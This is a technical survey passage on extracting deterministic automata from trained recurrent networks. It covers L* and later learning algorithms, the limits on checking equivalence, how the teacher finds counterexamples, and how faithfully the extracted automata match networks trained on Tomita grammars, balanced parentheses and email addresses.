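Rivest and Schapire found a way to add just one suffix. The learner replaces the first $j$ symbols of the counterexample by the prefix in $S$ that stands for the state the hypothesis reaches after them, and asks for the target's output on the result. In the example the hypothesis has only one state, so the replacement is always $\varepsilon$:

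| Symbols replaced ($j$) | String | Target's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coin, coin, coin, button | 1 |
| 1 | coin, coin, button | 1 |
| 2 | coin, button | 1 |
| 3 | button | 0 |
| 4 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

The first output is the target's answer on the counterexample, and the last is the hypothesis's answer. These differ by definition, so the output must change somewhere along the way, in this case between $j = 2$ and $j = 3$. There the learner has replaced "coin" by $\varepsilon$ in front of "button". The hypothesis sends both strings to the same state, but "button" separates them, so the learner adds "button" as a suffix.

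The same works for any hypothesis. Say the output changes when the learner replaces $ua$ by $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are prefixes in $S$, and let $d$ be the rest of the counterexample. Then $ua$ and $v$ had the same row, but adding the column $d$ makes their rows differ. If all prefixes in $S$ have different rows, $v$ was the only match for $ua$, so the table is no longer closed and $ua$ becomes a new state.

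The learner can use binary search instead of trying every $j$. This takes about $\log_2 m$ queries for a counterexample of length $m$. In the example, the learner tries only $j = 2$ and $j = 3$, since it already has the outputs at both ends.

### When L* is guaranteed to succeed

Suppose the alphabet has $k$ symbols, the minimal automaton for the target has $n$ states and the longest counterexample has $m$ symbols. L* is certain to find the minimal automaton under three conditions:

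- The target is deterministic, and the learner can reset it to its start state before each output query.
- The number of states $n$ is finite.
- The teacher is a perfect equivalence oracle. It confirms a hypothesis only if it agrees with the target on every string, and otherwise returns a genuine counterexample.

L* then needs at most $n$ equivalence queries, and a number of output queries that is polynomial in $n$, $k$ and $m$.

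The proof uses the fact that strings with different rows belong to different classes. The target has only $n$ classes, so the table never has more than $n$ distinct rows. Each counterexample adds at least one new distinct row, as shown above for Rivest and Schapire's version.

In Angluin's version, adding all prefixes of a counterexample $w$ and then making any needed repairs to the table always produces a new row. Suppose it did not. The table would still be closed, and it would be consistent, since repairing an inconsistency creates a new row. The hypothesis would therefore have the same states and transitions as before. When reading $w$, it would pass through the rows of $w$'s prefixes and end in the row of $w$, whose output is the target's output on $w$. The earlier hypothesis would then have been right about $w$, so $w$ would not be a counterexample.

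The first hypothesis has at least one state, so the teacher can give at most $n - 1$ counterexamples and confirms the $n$th hypothesis at the latest. A confirmed hypothesis is correct on every string, and it is minimal because it has at most $n$ states.

The number of output queries depends on how the learner treats counterexamples. With Rivest and Schapire's method, $S$ contains one prefix per state, so the table has $1 + nk$ rows and, for a Moore machine, at most $n$ columns. Including the binary searches, the learner makes $O(kn^2 + n \log m)$ output queries. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (Fujinami, Waga and colleagues, 2025) states this bound for its Moore version of L*. In Angluin's version, $S$ can grow to $n + m(n-1)$ prefixes, so the number of queries rises in proportion to the length of the counterexamples.

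A Mealy table starts with $k$ columns instead of one, so the learner has many more cells to fill when the alphabet is large. For balanced parentheses up to depth 5, with 28 symbols, the minimal Moore and Mealy machines both have seven states, so both tables have 197 rows. A DFA learner fills at most seven columns, or 1,379 cells, while a Mealy learner fills at least 28 columns, or 5,516 cells.

### What later algorithms change

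Kearns and Vazirani (1994) replaced the table with a discrimination tree. Its inner nodes are suffixes, its branches are outputs and its leaves are states. To find out which state a string leads to, the learner follows one path down the tree and asks only about the suffixes on that path. For the coffee DFA, the suffix at the root could be $\varepsilon$. If the target accepts the string, the string ends in a coffee, and this answer is enough to identify the state. If the target rejects it, the learner also asks about the suffix "button". The table needs both answers for every row.

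The tree saves output queries but requires more equivalence queries. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, note that Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm needs $n$ rounds for a DFA with $n$ states, while L* needs fewer. For the coffee DFA, L* needed two rounds and Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm would need three. They consider the smaller steps an advantage because these make it possible to stop the algorithm early when a network's behaviour isn't regular.

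Long counterexamples can leave long suffixes in the tree, which the learner then has to send repeatedly. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) presents TTT, which reorganises the tree to remove these suffixes, so that it stores no redundant observations. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), about a widely used automata learning library, describes newer variants of both L* and TTT that aim for fewer and shorter queries.

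*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presents L#. The algorithm keeps all observations in one tree, with a node for each input string seen so far, rather than in a table or a discrimination tree. Two nodes are "apart" if some continuation observed from both gave different outputs, so they can't be the same state of the target. The learner maintains a set of nodes that are all apart from each other. This set is called the basis and plays the role of $S$. The nodes one step beyond it form the frontier.

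If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, the learner has found a new state and moves the node into the basis. If two basis nodes are still possible matches for a frontier node, the learner takes a continuation that separates the two and tries it from the frontier node. The output rules out at least one of them. When the learner finds no new states, it assigns each frontier node a matching basis node, which gives a hypothesis. It first checks the hypothesis against the whole tree, and any conflict with an earlier observation is a counterexample that requires no new query.

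L# has the same $O(kn^2 + n \log m)$ bound as TTT and as L* with Rivest and Schapire's method. Vaandrager and colleagues compared the algorithms on models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states. L* with Rivest and Schapire's method sent the most symbols during learning, and a version of L# that chooses each input based on the previous outputs was always among the best. When they also counted the symbols used to test hypotheses, all the algorithms performed about equally.

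All of these algorithms reach the same final model if the teacher finds every counterexample, because the minimal automaton is unique. The choice of algorithm affects the number of queries and, if learning stops early, which hypothesis the learner ends with.

### Which conditions a network meets

A trained network meets the first condition. It is deterministic, and it can be reset simply by setting its hidden state back to $h_0$. It also gives an output for every string over its alphabet, no matter how different the string is from the training data.

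Resetting can be much harder with physical devices. Muškardin reports that some need a complete reboot, and that learning a three-state model of an implementation of the MQTT messaging protocol took about 260 seconds, while learning a simulated Mealy machine with 2,000 states took about one second. A program with access to a network's hidden state can save even more time by storing the vector reached after a prefix and processing each suffix from there.

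The second condition may fail, since a network that counts can have infinitely many classes. In exact arithmetic, L* then never finishes, because there is always another counterexample and another row to add. In a 2023 competition on extracting models from trained networks, Muškardin and colleagues found that five of the 11 networks in one track behaved like DFAs with two to nine states. For three others, whose behaviour wasn't regular, they capped learning at 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds.

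The perfect oracle is the least realistic condition. Output queries are easy to answer by running the network, but checking whether a network and a DFA are equivalent is undecidable in general (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*). In practice, the teacher therefore looks for counterexamples by testing. On larger benchmarks, testing typically takes more queries than learning (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, 2023).

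If the tests miss a counterexample, the learner stops too early and may merge states that should be separate. The extracted automaton still can't have more states than the network's minimal automaton, because different rows prove that the network treats two strings differently. For one of the competition networks, Muškardin and colleagues extracted a DFA with eight states and 100% accuracy. When they tested more thoroughly, they extracted one with ten states, so the minimal automaton for that network must have at least ten.

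## How can a learned automaton be checked against the network?

Testing alone can't confirm that a hypothesis and a network agree on every string. For some classes of network, no algorithm can decide this in every case, even with access to the network's weights. In practice, teachers draw random strings, compare the hypothesis with a simplified version of the network's state space, or build test strings from the hypothesis itself.

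### Limits on calculating the answer

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves several limits for networks trained as language models. After each symbol, the network gives a probability for every next symbol and for the end of the string. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities given to its symbols and to its end. The networks have one hidden layer, rational parameters and an update of the form $h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + b_{x_t})$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function and each symbol $x$ has its own vector $b_x$.

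Most of the automata in these results also assign weights to strings. A probabilistic deterministic automaton (PDFA) is a DFA with a probability on each transition and a probability of stopping in each state. A probabilistic automaton (PFA) may have several transitions for the same state and symbol, and the weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all paths that spell it. A weighted automaton (WFA) works the same way but allows any rational weights.

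| Network | Automaton | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\sigma(x) = \max(0, x)$ | PDFA, PFA or WFA | Do all strings have the same weight in both? | undecidable |
| ReLU | PDFA, PFA or WFA | How far apart are the two, by any distance measure? | not computable |
| ReLU | DFA | Does the DFA accept any string whose weight in the network is at least $c$? | undecidable |
| ReLU | PDFA, PFA or WFA | Do all strings up to length $m$ have the same weight? | EXP-hard |
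| any computable $\sigma$, weights of all strings sum to 1 | PFA | Do the weights of any string differ by more than $c$? | decidable |
| any computable $\sigma$, weights of all strings sum to 1 | PFA | Does this happen for a string up to length $N$? | decidable, but NP-hard |

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. EXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

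The first result follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. Siegelmann and Sontag had shown that a recurrent network can simulate any program by storing a stack of binary digits in a single unit. The unit stores the digits $w_1 w_2 \dots$ as the number $\sum_i w_i / 4^i$, so 101 becomes $1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64$. Another unit stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1.

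Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this halting unit to the output of a network whose alphabet has only one symbol, $a$. As long as the unit is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another $a$ and 1/2 to the end of the string. If the program halts, these probabilities change to 2/3 and 1/3. A one-state PDFA that always gives 1/2 and 1/2 is therefore equivalent to the network exactly when the program never halts.

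A similar argument covers networks that accept or reject strings. Suppose the network accepts a string if the halting unit is 1 after the network reads it. The network then accepts no strings exactly when the program never halts, so no algorithm can always tell whether such a network is equivalent to the DFA that rejects everything. This confirms the claim by Wickramasinghe and colleagues that equivalence with a DFA is undecidable, although the theorem they cite is about weights.

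Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if a DFA accepts exactly the strings with weight at least $c$. For ReLU networks, their result in the third row of the table seems to settle this. If the DFA in that row accepts every string, that row's question becomes whether any string has weight at least $c$. An algorithm for the open problem could answer that question by comparing the network with the DFA that rejects every string.

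These results apply only partly to trained networks. They rule out an algorithm that works for every network, but a particular network may be easy to check, as the first section's parity network with three hidden vectors is. The simulation also needs exact arithmetic. Each digit on the stack takes two more bits, so a unit with 24 bits of precision can hold only about 12 digits. The undecidability proofs use ReLU, and the two researchers left sigmoid and tanh for later work.

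A network running on an actual computer has finitely many states, so its equivalence with a DFA is decidable. An algorithm can run the two in parallel and visit every pair of states they can reach together. But for a DFA with five states and a network whose state is fifty 32-bit numbers, there could be $5 \cdot 2^{1600}$ pairs, which is too many to visit in practice.

The NP-hardness result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision, but it has little bearing on DFAs. The network in the proof ignores its input, gives the same probabilities at every step, and can be built with two bits per number. All the difficulty comes from the PFA, which has separate paths for each clause of a logical formula, whereas a DFA has only one path per string. The algorithm would also have to detect differences in weight that shrink exponentially as the strings get longer.

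A simple algorithm handles the decidable case. It goes through the strings one by one and adds up their weights in the network and in the PFA. Once both sums reach $1 - c$, no remaining string can have a weight above $c$ in either, so no remaining difference can exceed $c$. This relies on the network's weights summing to 1, and Marzouk and de la Higuera note that whether they do is undecidable for ReLU networks. The method does not work for networks that accept or reject, because their outputs on long strings count as much as those on short ones.

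The EXP-hardness result is also less discouraging than it looks. Its proof uses a one-symbol alphabet, which has only $m + 1$ strings up to length $m$. The problem is hard only because $m$ can be far larger than the number of digits needed to write it. With realistic lengths and larger alphabets, the main difficulty is the number of strings. There are 65,535 strings up to length 15 over two symbols, few enough to test them all, but over 28 symbols there are 637,421 up to length 4 and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ up to length 10.

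### Testing random strings

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to draw random strings and look for one on which the hypothesis and the network disagree. Mayr and Yovine, in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), applied this to neural networks with a probabilistic guarantee. The user chooses a distribution over strings, a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$. In the $r$th equivalence query, the teacher tests

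$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + r \ln 2\right)$$

strings, rounded up, and accepts the hypothesis if it finds no disagreement.

Suppose the hypothesis is wrong about more than a share $\varepsilon$ of strings. The probability that it is right on all $m$ independent strings is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $m set by the formula above, this is at most $\delta / 2^r$. Over all rounds, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \dots = \delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner never stops with a hypothesis whose error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

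For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the first query takes 530 strings and the tenth takes 1,154. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the alphabet. The guarantee holds for any architecture and doesn't require the network's language to be regular, but it doesn't ensure that the learner stops.

More seriously, the error bound holds only for the distribution the strings were drawn from. Muškardin describes two common distributions, both with uniformly random symbols. One draws the length of each string uniformly from a fixed range, and the other stops with a fixed probability after each symbol. The grammar 4 network from the first section was reliable only on short strings. A teacher that drew only strings of up to 15 symbols could accept the DFA for grammar 4 with a valid guarantee, even though the DFA would misdescribe the network on nearly all strings of length 200.

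Uniform sampling can also miss structure at moderate lengths. One example is the language of balanced parentheses with the letters a to z, when the hypothesis is correct only up to nesting depth 1. The shortest balanced string that the hypothesis wrongly rejects is (()). A uniformly random string of length four over the 28 symbols is (()) with probability $1/28^4$, or 1 in 614,656.

Longer strings give more chances, because letters can stand between the parentheses, but each further level of nesting is much rarer than the last. If the network has learned the language correctly, the shares of random strings of length 24 that are counterexamples are as follows:

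| Hypothesis correct up to depth | Share of counterexamples at length 24 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 240 |
| 2 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 3 | about 1 in 1.6 million |

For strings of this length, the depth-1 hypothesis satisfies the guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At depth 2, a test of 1,154 strings would have a less than 9% chance of finding a counterexample. Weiss and colleagues saw this in practice when they tested up to 1,000 random strings of each length on an LSTM. Their random search took 231 seconds to find a 24-symbol counterexample with nesting depth 3, and it found none deeper before the 400-second time limit.

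### Comparing the hypothesis with a partition of the hidden states

Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to decide which strings to try. They divide the space of hidden vectors into finitely many cells and treat the cells as the states of an abstract automaton, following Omlin and Giles. The first hidden vector to reach a cell determines the cell's output, and the successors of that vector determine its transitions. The teacher compares the hypothesis with this abstract automaton and asks the network to settle any disagreement. (For a handwritten-digit classifier without accessible hidden states, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting automata from neural networks using active learning*, use an automaton learned from training data in place of the abstract one.)

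The hypotheses of L* are minimal, so the abstract automaton is equivalent to the hypothesis only if each cell corresponds to exactly one hypothesis state, with matching start states, outputs and transitions. The teacher tries to build this map by exploring both automata in parallel:

1. It starts from the hidden vector $h_0$ and the hypothesis's start state, and assigns the cell of $h_0$ to that state.
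2. From each new cell, it reads every symbol, computing the next hidden vector with the network and the next state with the hypothesis.
3. If the network's output at the new vector differs from the hypothesis's output, there is a classification conflict. The string that led there is a counterexample, and the teacher returns it to the learner.
4. If the new vector lies in a cell already assigned to a different hypothesis state, there is a partitioning conflict, and the teacher has to find out which of the two automata is wrong.
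5. If the cell is new, the teacher assigns it to the current hypothesis state and later explores from it. If the cell already has the right state, the teacher goes no further along this path.
6. When it has no cells left to explore, it accepts the hypothesis.

In a partitioning conflict, two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same cell but to different hypothesis states. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix $s$ produces different outputs from these states, and a short search through the hypothesis finds it. The teacher then runs the network on $w_1 s$ and $w_2 s$. If the hypothesis is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network's outputs on them differ, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ shouldn't share a cell, and the teacher splits the cell and explores again. Several cells can belong to one hypothesis state without conflict, since the abstract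 automaton need not be minimal.

If there are only two possible outputs and the hypothesis and the abstract automaton differ on a string, one of them must be right. With more than two outputs, both can be wrong, which Marzouk counts as a weakness of the method. This seems a minor problem, since the teacher can still return the string as a counterexample.

The parity network from the first section shows how cells split. It has two units, $a$ and $b$, and its hidden state is always $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 0)$. Suppose there is only one cell at first and the hypothesis is the correct automaton, with states "even" and "odd". The cell is matched with "even" on the empty string $\varepsilon$. The string 1 takes the network to $(0, 1)$, which is in the same cell, but takes the hypothesis to "odd". The network and the hypothesis agree on both strings, with output 0 on $\varepsilon$ and 1 on 1,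 so the teacher has to split the cell.

If it separates vectors with $b > 1/2$ from the rest, $(1, 0)$ still shares a cell with $(0, 0)$, and the string 10, which leads to $(1, 0)$, causes another partitioning conflict. A second split, at $a = 1/2$, gives every vector its own cell, with two cells for "odd" and one for "even". The next exploration finds no conflict, and the teacher accepts the hypothesis.

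A partitioning conflict can also reveal a wrong hypothesis. For example, the earlier hypothesis handles parentheses only up to depth 1. One parenthesis is open after both `(` and `(()`, so a network that has learned the task is likely to have similar hidden vectors after the two strings. If those vectors lie in the same cell, the partitioning conflicts with the hypothesis, which moved to its rejecting state at the second opening parenthesis. The suffix `)` distinguishes the two hypothesis states. The network accepts both `()` and `(())`, but the hypothesis rejects `(())`, which is therefore a counterexample.

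In Weiss and colleagues' experiment, the teacher found this string in 1.2 seconds for a GRU and 1.6 seconds for an LSTM. It then found counterexamples each with one more level of nesting than the last, and reached depth 8 within 400 seconds.

### How the cells are split, and when the check fails

Weiss and colleagues split a cell by training a support vector machine to separate the vector that caused the conflict from those that reached the cell earlier. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side, and the version they use allows curved boundaries. If it fails to separate all the vectors, later conflicts can trigger further splits. Each split adds only one cell, so the number of cells doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state, as it does when each coordinate is cut into intervals.

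Starting with a single cell is risky, however. Suppose a network has learned Tomita grammar 4, which forbids 000. It accepts $\varepsilon$, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes a one-state DFA that accepts every string. The network's hidden vectors after these three strings are all accepting and all lie in the only cell, so the teacher finds no conflict and would accept the wrong DFA after checking three strings.

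Weiss and colleagues therefore take two precautions. Before accepting a hypothesis, the teacher also tries either 100 short random strings or two given strings, one in the target language and one outside it. The first split is also much more aggressive than later ones, cutting the space along the ten coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most to give up to 1,024 cells. The first counterexample came from the random strings for grammars 3, 4 and 7, the only Tomita grammars that contain all of $\varepsilon$, 0 and 1.

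The precautions matter a great deal. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs with layers of size 500 on random languages whose minimal DFAs had ten states. With the precautions, the extracted DFAs had ten states and agreed with the networks on all test strings. Without them, the DFAs averaged 1.7 states and agreed with the networks on only about 55% of strings.

Even with these precautions, acceptance doesn't prove that the hypothesis and the network are equivalent, as Weiss and colleagues point out. The teacher explores from only one hidden vector per cell, and other vectors in the cell may have different successors. The parity example is an exception because each cell ends up with only one reachable vector. In general, a proof would have to show that all reachable vectors in a cell give the same output and move to the same cell on each symbol. There may be infinitely many of these vectors, and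 the teacher has reached only some of them.

If time runs out before the teacher accepts a hypothesis, Weiss and colleagues return the last one L* produced and discard the abstract automaton, which was usually less accurate. Equivalence queries were rarely the bottleneck. In experiments on imperfectly trained networks, they took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while L* sometimes took more than five minutes to build its next hypothesis.

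### Splitting cells with a flat boundary

Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with a direct formula. To separate hidden vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, they assign every vector $x$ to a side according to the sign of

$$(h_2 - h_1) \cdot \left(x - \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\right).$$

The boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in higher dimensions, through the midpoint between the two vectors and at a right angle to the line joining them. Both splits in the parity example use such a boundary. For two vectors, Weiss and colleagues' support vector machine would give the same boundary, because by symmetry it consists of the points equally far from both. The methods differ when the teacher has to separate one vector from several. Wickramasinghe and colleagues then choose a pair, or use the mean of the other vectors in the cell as $h_1$ or $h_2$.

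Their teacher goes through strings in a fixed order and compares the hypothesis, the partition and the network on each. It stops if the strings are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample, if it has split cells more than ten times without finding a new counterexample, or if ten seconds have passed.

They tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars and 20 other regular languages, training a 16-unit LSTM and a 16-unit GRU on each language. The extracted DFA agreed with the network on all test strings for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The worst result, 68% agreement, was for an LSTM trained to accept strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. A DFA for this language needs 32 states to track the last five symbols, and the learner had found 28 when its time ran out.

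Hyperplanes were faster than support vector machines for both types of network, with p-values of 0.004 for LSTMs and just under 0.05 for GRUs. Total times are hard to compare because most runs lasted the full ten seconds, but the last split or counterexample also came earlier with hyperplanes. Starting with cells from k-means clustering, which groups nearby vectors, reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall.

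The high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the teacher had searched for counterexamples among the same strings used for testing. These were all strings up to length 15 for two-symbol alphabets and up to length 10 for three-symbol alphabets, so the results don't show whether the agreement holds for longer strings. It is also unclear how much the partition helped, because the experiments don't include a simpler method for comparison. The teacher already ran the network on each string, so it could have compared the outputs with the hypothesis directly.

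### Building tests from the hypothesis

A finite set of tests can prove equivalence if the number of states has a known bound. Muškardin describes how the W-method, which Chow developed for testing software designs, does this. Suppose the hypothesis has $n$ states and the network's minimal automaton has at most $m$. Each test string has four parts:

- an access string, which leads to one of the hypothesis's states
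- any one symbol, to test a transition from that state
- a middle part, which can be any string of up to $m - n$ symbols, including the empty string
- a suffix from a set $W$ that tells all the hypothesis's states apart

If the network and the hypothesis agree on all these strings, they agree on every string. The access strings lead to $n$ different states of the network's minimal automaton, because the network gave different outputs after them during learning. At most $m - n$ states remain, and each can be reached from one of those $n$ in at most $m - n$ symbols. The tests therefore cover every transition of that automaton, and the suffixes check where each one leads.

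In the parentheses example, the hypothesis for depth 1 has three states: none open, one open and failed. The suffixes $\varepsilon$ and `)` tell them apart. If the W-method allows for one extra state, the middle part of a test has at most one symbol. The tests then include the counterexample `(())`, which consists of the access string `(`, the symbol `(`, the middle part `)` and the suffix `)`, so the method is certain to find it. This takes $3 \cdot 28 \cdot (1 + 28) \cdot 2 = 4{,}872$ tests. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states, to 3.8 million for three and 3 billion for five.

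There is also no useful bound to give the method for a trained network. The network's minimal automaton may be infinite in exact arithmetic, and the bound from finite precision is far too large to use. The size of the target language's minimal DFA is no bound either, because the network may have learned a different language. Muškardin makes the same point about software, where a specification may have ten states but bugs in the implementation can add more. For Weiss and colleagues' email network, the target language is a short regular expression, but after 178 seconds L* had proposed a DFA with 134 states whose answers on the training strings were still close to random.

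The random W-method reduces the number of tests by giving up the guarantee. For each state of the hypothesis, it generates a fixed number of test strings, each consisting of the state's access string, a random middle part of fixed length and a random suffix from $W$. Muškardin considers this kind of testing the best practical way to find nearly all counterexamples. Uniform random tests are often sufficient too, but they tend to miss counterexamples in larger models.

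With a middle part of two symbols, a test from the "one open" state is `(())` if the middle part is `()` and the suffix is `)`. This has probability $1/28^2 \cdot 1/2$, or 1 in 1,568, which is about 400 times the probability that a uniformly random string of length four is `(())`. The advantage grows with depth. If the hypothesis is correct up to depth 4, its deepest state has the access string `((((`, and one of the five suffixes is `))))`. A test from that state is five opening parentheses followed by five closing ones with probability 1 in 3,920, compared with about 1 in $3 \times 10^{14}$ for a uniformly random string of length ten.

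Muškardin's automata learning library AALpy also has a transition-focused oracle. It walks randomly through the hypothesis, with a set probability at each step of choosing a symbol that changes the state rather than one that doesn't. For balanced parentheses, the letters a to z never change the state, so a walk that favours state changes consists mostly of parentheses until it reaches the rejecting state. This helps only if the network's errors depend on structure the hypothesis has already captured. For example, errors that occur only after fifty letters in a row would be harder to detect this way than with uniformly random strings.

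A teacher can combine these checks by first searching for counterexamples with a partition or guided tests, then testing random strings before accepting. The sampling guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on how the learner arrived at its hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues' 100 random strings are a small version of this. By the formula above, passing 100 tests in the first round supports only the claim that the error is at most about 5%, with $\delta = 0.01$, and only for strings of up to ten symbols.

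## How well do extracted automata reproduce the network's outputs?

Most experiments measure output fidelity on a set of test strings, so the result depends on which strings the researchers chose. Others score the automaton against the target language instead. In both cases the target language's DFA is a useful baseline, because its output fidelity equals the network's accuracy. If a network is 95% accurate on a test set, an extracted automaton describes it better than the target language's DFA only if it agrees with the network on more than 95% of those strings.

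### Networks trained on random automata

Weiss and colleagues ran the broadest test of extracted automata against the networks themselves. They generated 30 random minimal DFAs, ten of each size: five states and three symbols, five states and five symbols, and ten states and three symbols. On each DFA they trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, with two layers of 50, 100 or 500 units, for a total of 180 networks. They ran L* on each network with a 30-second limit and took its last hypothesis. They then compared this automaton with the network on the training strings and on 1,000 random strings of each length (10, 50, 100 and 1,000).

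The results are averages over 18 groups of ten networks. In 14 groups, the networks' test accuracy and the agreement between automata and networks at every length both rounded to 100%. The table shows the groups with the hardest targets, those with ten states.

| Network | Units per layer | Network's accuracy on the target | States in the automaton | Agreement with network, length 10 | Agreement with network, length 1,000 |
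|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 92% | 88% |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 100% | 99% |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 97% | 92% |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% | 100% |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |

The GRUs with 100 units have perfect rounded scores, but their automata have 23 states on average instead of ten. L* never produces more states than the network's behaviour requires, so some of these networks must differ from their targets on strings too rare to affect those scores.

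The results for the two groups of networks with 50 units are less encouraging. On the training strings, the extracted automata agreed with the LSTMs 89% of the time and with the GRUs 93%. The networks' accuracy on test strings of the same kind was 91% and 94%, respectively. The ten-state DFAs that generated the data would therefore have described these networks about as well as the extracted automata, which were seven times their size.

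When Weiss and colleagues left out the two precautions described in the previous section, the automata shrank in every group, not only for the 500-unit LSTMs mentioned there, because the teacher usually accepted the first hypothesis. They averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 states in 17 of the 18 groups, and agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%. The higher percentages can make an automaton look more faithful than it is. For the targets with five states and five symbols, automata with 1.8 states on average still agreed with the networks on 74% of strings, because an automaton that always gives the more common answer matches the network on every string that gets that answer.

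### Balanced parentheses and email addresses

For balanced parentheses, Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU and one LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, and allowed 400 seconds for extraction. They measured how often each extracted automaton agreed with its network on that network's roughly 44,600 training strings. These strings had parentheses nested up to 11 deep, and about 60% of them were balanced.

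| Network | Counterexamples from the hidden-state partition | Counterexamples from random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% |

With random strings, L* reached only nesting depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM. An automaton's score depends heavily on the choice of test strings. By the calculation in the previous section, an automaton that is correct up to depth 2 disagrees with a correct network on about 1 in 13,000 uniformly random strings of length 24. It would score over 99.99% on those strings, compared with 87% on the training strings.

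The score of 99.98% also doesn't show whether an automaton reproduces a network's errors, because both networks classified all their training strings correctly. During the GRU's extraction, the teacher found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the GRU accepted. L* included this error in its next hypothesis, which no longer described balanced parentheses up to any fixed depth. The random search never found an error of this kind.

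The LSTM trained on email addresses made more such errors, despite its perfect score on 2,000 test strings. The teacher returned seven counterexamples, six within five seconds and the other after eight. The network classified four of them correctly where the hypothesis did not, but it wrongly accepted the other three, 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, which have no @ sign. A 400-second random search found no counterexamples beyond the valid address the researchers had supplied at the start.

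A network with a perfect test score can still make errors like these. A network with an error rate of 0.15% has about a 5% chance of getting all 2,000 test strings right, since $(1 - 0.0015)^{2000} \approx 0.05$. Its error rate can also be much higher on strings unlike those in the test set. Weiss and colleagues cite Gorman and Sproat, whose network for writing out numbers made no errors on 2.2 million validation samples but made a few on a new set of 240,000.

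### The Tomita grammars: five states or thousands

Published results on the Tomita grammars differ by three orders of magnitude. Weiss and colleagues trained a 50-unit GRU on each of the seven grammars and extracted the correct minimal DFA from every network in under a second. The most recent results, from Slimi and colleagues, are similar. Their method uses no queries, but arranges recorded runs of the network in a tree and merges nodes that have the same output and similar hidden states. They report 100% agreement with the network for every grammar, using automata with one to four states. These are the textbook sizes, not counting the rejecting state that no input can leave. The figures replace earlier ones that Slimi and colleagues withdrew after finding errors in their code.

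Muškardin got very different results. The networks had two layers of 50 units and perfect scores on their training and validation strings. Muškardin ran L* on each network with three ways of finding counterexamples: Weiss and colleagues' program, random sampling with a probabilistic guarantee, and tests built from the hypothesis. Each run had a 500-second limit. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton, with the number of counterexamples in brackets.

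| Grammar | States the language needs | Hidden-state partition | Random sampling | Tests built from the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 (1) | 25 (4) | 46 (11) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 4 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 5 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

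For grammar 3, two methods stopped at the textbook DFA with five states, while the third continued to 3,945 states. All three methods agreed only for grammar 4. L* adds states only when the network's outputs require them, so six of the seven networks must have learned something other than their target language.

Two entries in the partition column are odd. For grammar 7, the method stopped at two states, but the language needs five. A two-state DFA that rejects any string can't accept $\varepsilon$, 0 and 1, because it would never leave its accepting start state. All three strings belong to grammar 7, and L* queries the network on each of them directly. Unless the entry is a misprint, the network must have rejected at least one, plausibly the empty string, which is easy to leave out of a training set. An automaton that accepts everything except $\varepsilon$ has two states. The same mistake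 would explain the result for grammar 5, where an automaton that is right about everything except $\varepsilon$ needs five states instead of four.

Muškardin measured accuracy by the number of states and didn't report how often any of these automata agreed with the networks. The results of a second experiment on grammar 3 give some idea of the agreement, because they include the number of tests each hypothesis passed before a counterexample was found.

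| Round | States, random sampling | Tests until a counterexample | States, tests built from the hypothesis | Tests until a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
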